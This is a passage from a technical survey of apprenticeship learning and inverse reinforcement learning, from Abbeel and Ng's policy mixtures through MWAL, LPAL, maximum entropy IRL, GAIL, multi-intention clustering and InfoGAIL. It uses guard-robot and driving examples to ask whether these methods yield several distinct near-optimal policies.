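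Each bracket on the right measures how far one policy falls short of the expert. No bracket can be negative, because no policy can outperform an optimal expert. If the mixture matches the expert exactly, the left side is zero, so every bracket with a positive weight must be zero. Every policy in the mixture is therefore optimal for w*, even though the program never learned w*. Geometrically, an average of points lies on a face only if every point with positive weight lies on that face.

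The conclusion is weaker when the match is only approximate. If the mixture is within ε of the expert and w* has length at most 1, the left side is at most ε. Each term on the right is then also at most ε, so a policy with weight λ falls short of the expert by at most ε/λ.

For the guard robot, the expert is optimal when both doors matter equally, with w* = (0.707, 0.707). After the third round of the plain search, ε is 0.186 and the dock policy's weight is 0.254, so the dock policy can fall short by at most 0.733. It actually falls short by 0.707, the whole value of the expert's policy. The bound is weak for policies with small weights. If the error is 0.01, a designer who wants every policy to be within 0.1 of the best should keep only those with a weight of at least 0.1.

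This result is the best argument for calling the 2004 mixture diverse in the demanding sense, which requires several different policies that are each near-optimal. It applies only when the expert's feature expectations lie on an edge or a larger face. If only one deterministic policy is optimal for a reward, an expert who follows it has feature expectations at a corner, and a mixture that matches her exactly can contain only policies with those same feature expectations.

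Suppose the guard robot's expert is at A. If the search starts at C, the first reward is (1, 0), the solver returns A, and the program moves all the way to A, which leaves the dock with no weight. A search that starts at B also finishes at A in one step. If the search starts at A, the distance is zero before the first round and the returned set is just A.

More generally, a list passes the stopping test if it contains a policy that matches the expert, wherever the expert's point lies. Suppose the robot could also patrol, spending half of every night at each door. The patrol's point would be (0.5, 0.5), the same as the expert's. A search that started with the patrol would stop at once and return one policy. A search that started from A would return the front-door and back-door policies and never find the patrol. The expert herself might patrol as one fixed routine, so a lottery over several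 policies doesn't show that she behaved in several ways.

The argument about faces does not apply if the expert lies inside the polytope. She is then optimal only for the zero reward, so some of the brackets can be negative, and a policy that does much better than she does can balance one that does much worse.

### A fourth post

If the guard robot can now use the hall, it can keep both doors in view all night. This policy, D, is at (1, 1). The polytope becomes a square with the expert at its centre, (0.5, 0.5). Her behaviour is the same, but she is no longer optimal for a reward that values both doors.

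Several lotteries now match her exactly:

- half A and half B
- half C and half D
- a quarter of each.

A and B can each have weight s for any s from 0 to 0.5, as long as C and D each have weight 0.5 − s. Starting with a weight of 0.25 on each of the four, Carathéodory's procedure can either increase s until C and D are removed or decrease s until A and B are removed.

The policies that the projection method returns depend on where it starts. When it starts from A, the best policy for the first reward is B, and the method stops with an equal mix of A and B. When it starts from C, the first reward is (0.5, 0.5) and the best policy for it is D. The line from C to D passes through the expert, so the method stops with an equal mix of C and D. The two searches used the same expert, features and solver, but returned sets with no policy in common.

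The policies also differ in quality. If each door is worth 1, the expert scores an average of 1 a night. A and B also score 1 each, while C scores 0 and D scores 2. Both lotteries average 1 because they match the expert. A designer who inspected the second list could pick D and do twice as well as the expert, but a robot that followed the second lottery would do nothing useful on half its nights.

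A different algorithm can return a different result. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) adapts Syed and Schapire's method, in which the reward weights cannot be negative and the final mixed policy gives each round's policy equal probability. For this robot, D is the best reply to any positive weights, so the method would choose D in every round and return a single policy that beats the expert. This result depends more on the assumption that no feature is harmful than on the expert's behaviour.

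The expert's point limits which lotteries are possible and sometimes leaves little choice, as at a corner. Elsewhere, the spread of the returned set also depends on the starting policy, how the solver breaks ties and the rule for assigning weights. The spread is therefore not good evidence of how many good solutions the task has.

### Differences the features leave out

All these methods work only with points in the polytope, so they cannot distinguish two policies that correspond to the same point, such as the hospital robot's policies of taking the north corridor and taking the south corridor.

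Averages can also hide how features occur together. With an even mix of A and B, the guard robot always has one door in view, while with an even mix of C and D it sees both doors on some nights and neither on others. Both mixes have feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). If the building's owner mainly wants to avoid nights when neither door is watched, the first mix is far better, but a weighted sum of these two features can't represent that preference.

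Feature totals can also omit the order of events. Abbeel and Ng include not changing lanes too often among the things a driver cares about, but none of their 15 driving features records lane changes. A car that stays in each lane for a minute and a car that weaves between lanes could have nearly the same totals, and the algorithm would treat them as the same style of driving.

The designer can add features. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of one feature for every state-action pair, which makes the feature expectations identical to the occupancy measure. Policies that behave differently in the states they visit then correspond to different points. But k becomes very large, and so do the bounds on the number of rounds and demonstrations.

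Finer features also don't make the search return alternatives. Without a feature for the corridor, the hospital robot's two routes have the same feature averages, and the program returns whichever route the solver happens to find. Suppose the robot gains a feature for being in the north corridor, and its expert always goes north. The two routes now have separate corners, and the expert's average is at the north route's corner. An exact match can contain only the north route, because going south would move the average away from hers. The feature brings both routes into the final mixed policy only if the expert uses both.

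## From 2006: methods that settle on one policy

Most researchers who followed Abbeel and Ng wanted a single policy instead of a list. Many policies, and many lotteries over policies, can match the same expert, so each new method needed a rule for choosing among them, and that rule determines how much of their variety remains.

In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed maximum margin planning, which learns one reward function and plans with it. The reward is supposed to make the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no such reward exists, for instance because the demonstrator makes mistakes. The guard robot's expert, who splits her nights between the front door and the back door, is another example. Any reward under which she is optimal makes the two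 posts tie, so neither can beat the other by a margin. The method therefore works poorly in the same situation that lets the 2004 mixture contain several good policies.

### Equal shares for every round

Syed and Schapire kept the lottery in 2007 but changed how the program finds the policies and their probabilities. Their version of the game between the learner's policy and the worst-case reward uses weights that can't be negative and must sum to 1. Their program, MWAL, starts with equal weights on all k features and repeats these steps for T rounds:

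1. Solve for the best policy under the current weights.
2. Compare its feature expectations with the expert's.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β^g, where β is a number below 1 and g is larger the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature. Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the features on which the policy trails the expert, so the next policy has to do better on them. At the end, the policy from each of the T rounds gets probability 1/T, and a policy chosen in several rounds gets 1/T for each.

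For the guard robot with three posts, the two doors tie in the first round. If the solver returns the front door, the back door's weight rises and the next round returns the back door, which makes the weights equal again. After an even number of rounds, the lottery gives each door a probability of one half. It never includes the charging dock, because at least one door always has a positive weight.

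The mixture's value is at least the expert's value plus v* minus ε, where v* is the largest margin over the expert that a mixed policy can guarantee under the worst-case weights. v* is never negative, and it is positive if some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature. As with the 2004 mixture, at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee on its own, but a designer would need to know the true reward to identify it.

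The log k bound on the number of rounds improves on the 2004 formula only when there are many features. With 15 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest feature total, both give about 11,000 rounds. With 1,500 features, the log k bound gives about 30,000 rounds, while the 2004 formula gives more than a million.

### One policy from a linear program

A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the lottery with one stationary policy, on the grounds that such a policy is simpler to describe and behaves more naturally. Their method searches over occupancy measures instead of policies. The discounted counts x(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, have to satisfy a bookkeeping rule for every state:

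visits to s = chance of starting in s + γ × arrivals in s from all states.

The rule is linear in x. Syed and colleagues prove that every nonnegative x that obeys it is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). They fix that policy and show that the bookkeeping equations then have only one solution because γ is below 1.

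This also proves the theorem behind the conversion from a lottery to a stationary policy. If the lottery gives probability λ_j to a policy with occupancy measure x_j, each x_j satisfies the linear rule, so the average Σ λ_j x_j does too and is therefore the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. That policy has the same expected total reward as the lottery whenever the reward depends only on the state and action.

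The linear program, LPAL, doesn't need a lottery. It finds the x that satisfies the rule and maximises the smallest lead over the expert across all k features. A standard solver finds x in one call, and x determines the policy. If the solver stops at a corner of the feasible set, that policy randomises in at most k − 1 states.

In gridworlds modelled on those of 2004, the linear program was much faster than MWAL. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, it took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value. The quickest version of MWAL took 1,128 seconds.

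A driving experiment showed the drawback of letting the solver choose the policy. The researchers designed three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. "Fast" drove at top speed but kept hitting cars and leaving the road, "Avoid" never hit a car, and "Road" never left the road. They then scored each learned policy under 10,000 random sets of reward weights.

| Expert | Expert's average value | MWAL | LPAL |
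|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods beat every expert, but LPAL did so by much less. Syed and colleagues say that when several policies are better than the expert's, LPAL fails to break the "ties" well. The ties follow from the objective, because no policy can drive faster than the "Fast" expert and so the smallest lead over that expert can't exceed zero. A policy that copies the expert's crashes and one that drives as fast without crashing both score zero, so LPAL can return either. Each MWAL policy is optimal for some set of weights that are all positive, so no other policy can match it on every feature and beat it on some. That probably explains the difference, although the paper leaves the question open.

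### Two loops from a junction

The theorem's conversion preserves every expected total but not the pattern of behaviour over time. Suppose a patrol robot starts at a junction where two loops of equal length begin and end. One policy always takes the left loop, and another always takes the right. If the robot picks one of these policies at random, with equal probability, and keeps to it, its first three laps all follow the same loop with probability 1.

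Both policies pass through the junction equally often, so the averaged counts for "left" and "right" are equal. The converted policy therefore chooses each direction with probability 1/2 every time it reaches the junction. The second and third laps each match the first with probability 1/2, so all three agree with probability 1/4.

The two robots earn the same under every reward on states and actions, even if the designer uses a separate feature for each state-action pair. They would still look different. The converted robot usually covers both loops within three laps, which a security firm may like, but no one can separate it into a "left" robot and a "right" robot anymore.

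The loss depends on what the state leaves out. If the state also recorded which loop the robot had just finished, only the left-loop policy would reach the junction from the left, and it always goes left again. The converted policy would then choose a loop at random once and repeat it, exactly as the lottery does. The conversion also loses nothing for the guard robot, because that robot makes only one choice a night.

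### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues objected that many policies and mixtures of policies match the expert's feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing between them. From the probability distributions over whole paths that match those expectations, they chose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and equals −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) over all paths ζ. It is zero if one path is certain and highest if all paths are equally likely.

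For a world without chance, maximising entropy under the matching constraint gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) is the vector of feature totals along the path, θ is the vector of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and a path whose reward is lower by log 2, or about 0.69, is half as likely.

To fit θ, the program starts with some weights and works backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that leave each state. These sums give the probability of each action. It then works forwards to find how often the resulting policy visits each state, which gives the policy's feature totals. The gradient is the expert's totals minus the policy's, so the program raises the weight of any feature whose total is too low, and repeats.

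The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave. If two different distributions both matched the expert and had the highest possible entropy, their average would also match the expert and have even higher entropy, which is a contradiction. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey refer to "the unique distribution" in a workshop abstract with the same title. But the reward weights need not be unique. If two features always have the same value, only the sum of their weights matters.

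Ziebart and colleagues call their method's output "a single stochastic policy". They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features such as road type and sharp turns. Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. This test reduces the learned distribution to one route per trip, which suits navigation but reveals little about the alternatives. They also report the average log probability of the recorded routes, which depends on the whole distribution. It was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for a model that assigns probabilities one action at a time.

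### A distribution over rewards

That comparison model came from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. Their method assigns a prior probability to every reward function and updates these probabilities using the demonstrations, rather than choosing one reward. The update requires a model of how likely the expert is to take each action under a given reward. According to Ziebart and colleagues, this model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

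A program could get several policies from the resulting posterior distribution by drawing a few rewards from it and solving for the best policy under each. Suppose that, after observing a few trips, the hospital robot assigns equal probability to two sets of weights for the bay and the ward, (1, 0) and (0.1, −0.9). The best route goes through the ward under the first set and along a corridor under the second, so the robot would end up with two policies.

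But a robot that must act usually uses the policy with the highest expected value, so the result is again a single policy. Value is linear in the weights, so a policy's expected value over the posterior equals its value under the average weights, here (0.55, −0.45). Under these weights, the ward route is worth 4.05 and a corridor is worth 4.01. The robot would therefore always cut through the ward, even though there is a 50% chance that this route is worth nothing. Using only the most probable reward, another common shortcut, also gives one policy.

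Even if a program kept the draws, their variety would reflect the learner's uncertainty about the reward, which more demonstrations would tend to reduce. The draws also wouldn't distinguish the north corridor from the south, because the two tie under every reward in the posterior.

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, use almost the same model of action but do not compute a posterior. They adjust one reward until the policy it produces matches the expert's action frequencies as closely as possible. Their policies give every action some probability, and they note that this makes the solution unique if the expert is deterministic.

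### When different rewards lead to different policies

Identifiability results describe which rewards remain possible even if the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. As noted earlier, when experts receive a bonus for acting randomly, every way of assigning values to states corresponds to one such reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give its formula for a bonus of λ times the entropy of each choice:

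f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where π is the expert's policy and v(s) is the value assigned to state s.

Many rewards lead to the same policy in the world where the expert acted. On a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers, one for each action in each cell. The policy fixes three independent probabilities per cell, or 75 numbers, so the reward still has 25 degrees of freedom.

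The rewards can come apart when the world changes. Suppose a robot faces two buttons, each of which opens a door to a different room where it will stay for good. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 1, consider two rewards:

- Everything is worth zero.
- Pressing the left button costs 9, and the left room then pays 1 at every step.

The left room is worth 10 on arrival, or 9 one step earlier, which exactly offsets the penalty for pressing the button. Under both rewards, the robot presses each button half the time.

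Now an electrician swaps the wires. If everything is worth zero, the robot still presses each button equally often. Under the other reward function, the left button carries a penalty of 9 and leads nowhere useful, while the right button has no penalty and opens the room with the reward, so the robot almost always presses right. Changing the discount factor also makes the two reward functions lead to different behavior. With γ at 0.5 and the original wiring, the reward in the left room no longer makes up for the penalty, so under the second reward function the robot presses right more than 99.9% of the time.

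More varied demonstrations help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's policies under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. They were motivated by a problem in economics, where a model fitted to people's behaviour under one set of rules may fail when a government changes the rules.

Some differences between rewards never matter for planning with a given discount factor. If the penalty of 9 were for entering the left room instead of pressing the left button, it would move with the wires and the robot would still choose evenly. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a family of such adjustments, called potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Skalse and colleagues generalised the question in *Invariance in policy optimisation and partial identifiability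 in reward learning* (2022), which compares the rewards that can't be distinguished using a given source of data with those that are interchangeable for a particular use, such as planning.

A feasible set of rewards that spans several behaviours in a new environment could yield different policies there. But each would rest on a guess about what one expert wants, and a policy that is excellent under one guess may be poor under another. The 2025 work on closed-form reward centroids takes the usual approach of planning with an average of the rewards in the set, which gives one policy.

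### Matching the occupancy measure

Inverse reinforcement learning was slow because most methods had to solve a full planning problem every time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy comes out if a learner infers a reward and then optimises it, and whether the learner could find that policy directly. They proved that the two-stage procedure is equivalent to minimising

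(mismatch between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures) − (entropy of the learner's policy).

How the mismatch is measured depends on which rewards the learner considers. If it considers only weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the mismatch is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the mismatch is the largest shortfall on any one feature, as in MWAL and LPAL. If the learner considers every possible reward on states and actions and has no preference among them, it must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

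If the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, only one stationary policy is possible, by the theorem of Syed and colleagues. When the match is looser, the entropy term determines the policy. Ho and Ermon prove that this term is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so the argument that made Ziebart's solution unique applies again. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also attributes the uniqueness of the optimal policy to the entropy term.

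Exact matching is impractical in a large world because a few recordings contain no visits to most states. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, uses a softer measure of mismatch, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which it estimates with a second neural network called the discriminator. GAIL runs the current policy, trains the discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and then adjusts the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If the occupancy measures are equal, no discriminator can do better than guessing. The policy passes through thousands of versions, but each overwrites the one before, so only the last remains. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL doesn't recover a reward function either.

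In the junction example, suppose the recordings come from two guards, one who always takes the left loop and one who always takes the right. A stationary policy that chooses either loop with equal probability at each return to the junction has exactly their combined occupancy measure, so a perfect run of GAIL produces a policy that behaves like neither guard. In practice, GAIL may instead learn only one of the loops, a failure called mode collapse. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) contrasts GAIL with a method by Finn and colleagues that matches the distribution of whole trajectories. This distribution is different for the two guards than for the random policy, but a policy that depends only on the current position still couldn't reproduce the guards' distribution.

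### Does entropy produce diversity?

Maximum entropy methods do keep some alternatives that other methods drop. If the hospital robot's expert always takes the north corridor and the features don't distinguish the corridors, LPAL may return either one, depending on the solver. A maximum entropy learner gives both corridors the same probability, so it finds a good route that the expert never used, without a diversity objective.

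Entropy methods also give more probability to alternatives that are nearly as good than to useless ones. With λ at 0.1, an action whose value is 0.1 below the best gets 37% of the best action's probability, while one that is 1 below gets less than 0.01%. But these methods don't exclude bad behaviour altogether. In Ziebart's method, the designer can't simply turn the randomness down, because the expert's averages determine θ. When the expert's average lies at the centre of the guard robot's four posts, maximum entropy puts the robot at each post, including the useless dock, on a quarter of the nights.

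Another problem is that entropy is calculated over paths, many of which may be trivial variations of one route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a wide corridor or a narrow one of the same length, and the features treat them alike. In the wide corridor it can keep to the left or the right at each of ten steps, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 paths. The narrow corridor has only one. Ziebart's formula gives all 1,025 paths equal probability, so the robot uses the narrow corridor only about once in a thousand trips, even though a person would say there are just two routes.

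A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time would split the trips evenly between these corridors, but it can give equally good paths different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each path a third of the probability. The action-by-action model gives half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others, and these shares change if the driver makes the trip in reverse. Neither model measures how different the routes are.

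Entropy even favours the loss that occurred at the junction. A lottery between the loops makes one random choice per episode, worth log 2 of entropy, while the coin-tosser makes one on every lap and gains log 2 each time. An entropy bonus therefore favours constant switching over two stable habits. It makes one policy random and can spread that randomness over good options, but it doesn't return several different policies that are each near-optimal.

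### Evidence from language models

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues tested these ideas on language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the expert is a set of example texts. Standard fine-tuning uses maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to behavioural cloning because it raises the probability of each token in the examples given the text before it.

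Their main alternative is a version of an IRL method called IQLearn. For each token in the examples, it minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ v(s′))²,

where v is a learned value for a piece of text and s′ is the text after the new token. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The squared term links each token's probability to the change in value it brings, so information about the rest of the text can affect earlier choices. Setting λ to zero gives maximum likelihood again.

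The researchers fine-tuned T5 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM2 model. The tasks were summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. They measured the T5 models' diversity with Self-BLEU and per-token entropy. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap in wording, so a high score means low diversity. Per-token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

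On the T5 models, IQLearn improved task performance slightly over maximum likelihood and improved diversity more. The paper charts the diversity results but doesn't give a number for the gain. For translation quality, where higher scores are better, maximum likelihood scored 32.34 on the test set and IQLearn scored between 33.69 and 35.68, depending on λ. But with PaLM2, maximum likelihood gave some of the best trade-offs between performance and diversity at lower accuracy.

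A third learner, which used maximum likelihood plus an entropy bonus at each token, is the most useful comparison for the claim about entropy. In mathematics, its performance fell sharply as the bonus grew. In summarisation, a bonus of 0.1 ruined the large models trained with maximum likelihood or GAIL. So extra randomness alone was a poor way to get text that was both varied and good. Wulfmeier and colleagues hypothesise that IRL does better because it can spread probability over complete texts instead of single tokens.

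Letting the model learn from its own generated text as well as the examples barely changed accuracy in mathematics but increased diversity considerably. It also slows training, because generating a batch of text with the smallest T5 model took 443 milliseconds, compared with 196 milliseconds for an IQLearn update.

A single policy suits a language model better than the patrol robot, because the model's state contains everything it has written so far. It can therefore start an answer in one style and keep to it. If half the examples solve a problem by algebra and half by drawing a diagram, one policy can reproduce both methods, each from beginning to end. Converting a lottery to a stationary policy then loses nothing within a text.

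It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuned models had several such methods. Self-BLEU compares wording, so it can rate two paraphrases of one solution as diverse and two different solutions in similar words as alike. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their measures give little information about how useful the variety would be in later training. They also scored quality and diversity separately, so they did not check whether each varied answer was good.

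## From 2011: recovering several behaviours from mixed demonstrations

The methods described so far assume that the demonstrations come from one expert with one aim. In practice, they often come from several people, or from one person who acts differently on different days. The demonstrations then contain several behaviours, which the learner must separate.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose a parked van blocks the middle of a road. Half the drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. A program that predicts a single lateral position by minimising squared error will predict the average, zero, and steer into the van. Its average squared error is 4. Always passing on the left would give a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 16 on the other half, an average of 8, so minimising squared error favours the crash over a safe pass.

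Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe the same failure for a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. Similarly, a robot arm can often reach the same point with quite different joint angles, and averaging those angles may put the hand somewhere else.

The 2004 lottery avoids this because each car follows one complete policy and can pass on one side. But those policies need not resemble the drivers' own styles. To recover those styles, a program has to group the recordings by style, usually without labels.

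### One reward per cluster

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues treated recovering several behaviours from mixed demonstrations as a clustering problem. They assume that each trajectory, or recorded run, follows one of K reward functions. For example, a driver might want to reach the shop safely one day and be rushing to a meeting the next.

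Their program uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some of the information is missing. Here the missing information is which reward each trajectory follows. The user chooses K, and the program gives each cluster j random reward weights θ_j and a random share ρ_j of the trajectories. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a policy π_j for each cluster's reward. As in Bayesian IRL, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, here exp(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.
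2. For each trajectory i and cluster j, multiply ρ_j by the probability that π_j gives to every action in the trajectory. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1 for each trajectory. This gives z_ij, the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j.
3. Set each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all the trajectories.
4. Run IRL once for each cluster to update θ_j, counting trajectory i with weight z_ij.

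Suppose two clusters have equal shares and a trajectory has three steps. If the first cluster's policy gives each observed action a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives each 0.3, the products are 0.512 and 0.027. The trajectory then belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.95. Longer trajectories usually separate the clusters further, because each step multiplies the ratio between the two products.

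The first test used a small grid with puddles. One expert walked around the puddles in five trajectories, and another ignored them in seven. The researchers set K, the number of clusters, to 5, and the program returned two distinct policies and three copies. K is therefore an upper limit on the number of behaviours.

For the second test, a person drove on a simulated highway in four styles:

- "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road.
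- "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road.
- "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

The reward features were speed, collisions and visits off the road, together with their negatives. The program used ten rounds of EM to group between ten seconds and two minutes of driving into at most six clusters. It then received a new trajectory in the "Student" style and had to drive well according to the Student's reward. It did better than both a learner that used only the new trajectory and one that pooled all the recordings as if they came from a single expert. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues concluded that pooling the recordings was a mistake.

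This result shows that the clusters help the program serve one driver. The program uses the new trajectory to estimate each cluster's probability, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and plans for the merged reward. The result doesn't test a set of policies, because the program acts on only one.

Averaging rewards is much safer than averaging actions. Suppose one group of drivers gets +1 for passing the van on the left, −1 for passing on the right and −10 for hitting it, while the other group has the first two numbers swapped. The averages are 0, 0 and −10, so the car must still miss the van but may pass on either side. But to get both styles, a user has to keep the two rewards separate and solve for a policy under each.

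The clusters also separate demonstrations by aim rather than by way of acting. If all the drivers care only about missing the van, one reward explains both the left-hand and the right-hand passes, so EM has no basis for separating them. "Safe" and "Demolition" are clearly different behaviours, but each is good only under its own reward, so "Demolition" is of no use to someone who wants two good ways to drive home.

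### Inferring the number of rewards

In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to choose K. Their paper *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* extends Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution over groupings with no fixed limit on the number of groups.

The program updates one trajectory's cluster assignment at a time. Regardless of what the trajectory contains, it first gives each existing cluster a probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, and a new cluster a probability proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and nine other trajectories in clusters of six and three, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program draws a cluster from these probabilities, and a new cluster gets a random reward from the prior. If the drawn cluster's reward explains the trajectory at least as well as the current one,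 the program moves the trajectory to that cluster. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the current one. It then adjusts each cluster's reward in a similar way. Repeating these steps many times produces samples of plausible groupings and rewards.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) had taken a related approach a year earlier. According to Choi and Kim, it estimates a separate reward for every trajectory and links them through a shared prior, but does not group them.

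Choi and Kim tested their method on a highway with three simulated drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third drove more slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table shows the average value lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the driver's true one.

| Method | Value lost | Clusters found |
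|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL on each trajectory separately | 0.52 | none |
| EM with K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when K was set to the correct number of clusters. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and the figure of 2.2 clusters suggests that EM often merged two drivers. Extra clusters helped, so EM users would probably do better to set K too high and discard the duplicates.

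They also collected three games of *Mario Bros.* from each of four players. One was good at everything, one collected coins and avoided killing enemies, one killed enemies and avoided coins, and one ignored both and ran for the finish. The program found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's games with the all-round player's and split the enemy killer's games between two clusters.

The researchers then let a program play under each cluster's reward. It averaged 21.6 coins and 1.6 kills under the coin collector's reward, and 7.6 coins and 2.8 kills under the main enemy-killer reward. This is better evidence of a diverse set than either highway experiment, because each reward produced a policy that someone could run and compare. The second enemy-killer cluster, with 7.9 coins and 1.9 kills, adds less evidence and may reflect one unusual game more than a separate style.

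*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) clusters the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those clusters, which makes the starting point less arbitrary. The initial clustering still can't separate behaviours that have the same features.

### Mode collapse and the choice of divergence

Clustering with IRL requires solving a planning problem for every cluster, which is slow in large environments. GAIL, which trains its policy against a discriminator, avoids this step but can fail to reproduce some of the demonstrated behaviours.

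Suppose a GAIL policy has collapsed to always passing the van on the left, while the expert uses both sides equally. Left-hand passes are then twice as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's, so an ideal discriminator gives each one a one-in-three chance of being the expert's. It would give a right-hand pass a much better score, but the policy improves by comparing the scores of its own runs, and none of them go right. The policy therefore gets no signal to pass on the right, and the collapse can persist.

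The way a learner measures its mismatch with the expert also matters. Many methods use an f-divergence, which compares the expert's distribution p with the learner's distribution q:

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

With f(u) = u log u, this becomes the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is very large if the learner almost never does something the expert does. With f(u) = −log u, it becomes the reverse KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is very large if the learner does something the expert almost never does.

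In this example, drivers pass the van on the left 49% of the time, pass it on the right 49% of the time and hit it 2% of the time. The learner can represent only two policies. The "one-sided" policy passes left 98% of the time, passes right 1% and hits the van 1%. The "wide" policy aims at the middle with a lot of random variation, so it passes on each side 25% of the time and hits the van 50%. A lower divergence means a closer match to the drivers.

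| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.58 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.27 |

Forward KL is clearly lower for the policy that crashes half the time, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is slightly lower for it. Only reverse KL is lower for the safe policy, which reproduces only one of the two behaviours.

Ke and colleagues show that behavioural cloning minimises forward KL, while GAIL uses Jensen-Shannon divergence. They recommend reverse KL to cause mode collapse deliberately, arguing that one demonstrated behaviour is enough for many tasks. In their experiments, minimising reverse KL reproduced one of the demonstrator's behaviours, while the other two divergences led to unsafe blends.

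*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also notes that researchers often prefer reverse KL because blending can be dangerous. A designer can switch between divergences fairly easily. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour et al., 2019) presents an adversarial training problem that covers both forward and reverse KL. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence from the demonstrations instead of fixing it in advance.

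None of these choices produces a diverse set by itself. The conflict in the table arises because the learner can't represent both sides without also including the middle. A policy that matched the expert exactly would have zero divergence under every measure, so another solution is to make the learner better at representing separate behaviours.

### InfoGAIL

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input c, called a latent code, so the policy becomes π(a|s, c). The program draws c at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. This brings back the 2004 lottery's single random choice per episode, but one neural network now holds all the policies.

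The network could simply ignore the code. To prevent this, InfoGAIL trains a second network, Q, to guess the code from the resulting behaviour, and it rewards the policy when the guess is right. The full objective is

min over π and Q, max over D, of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L_I(π, Q) − λ₂H(π).

D is the discriminator and H(π) is the policy's entropy, both as in GAIL. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. The new term is

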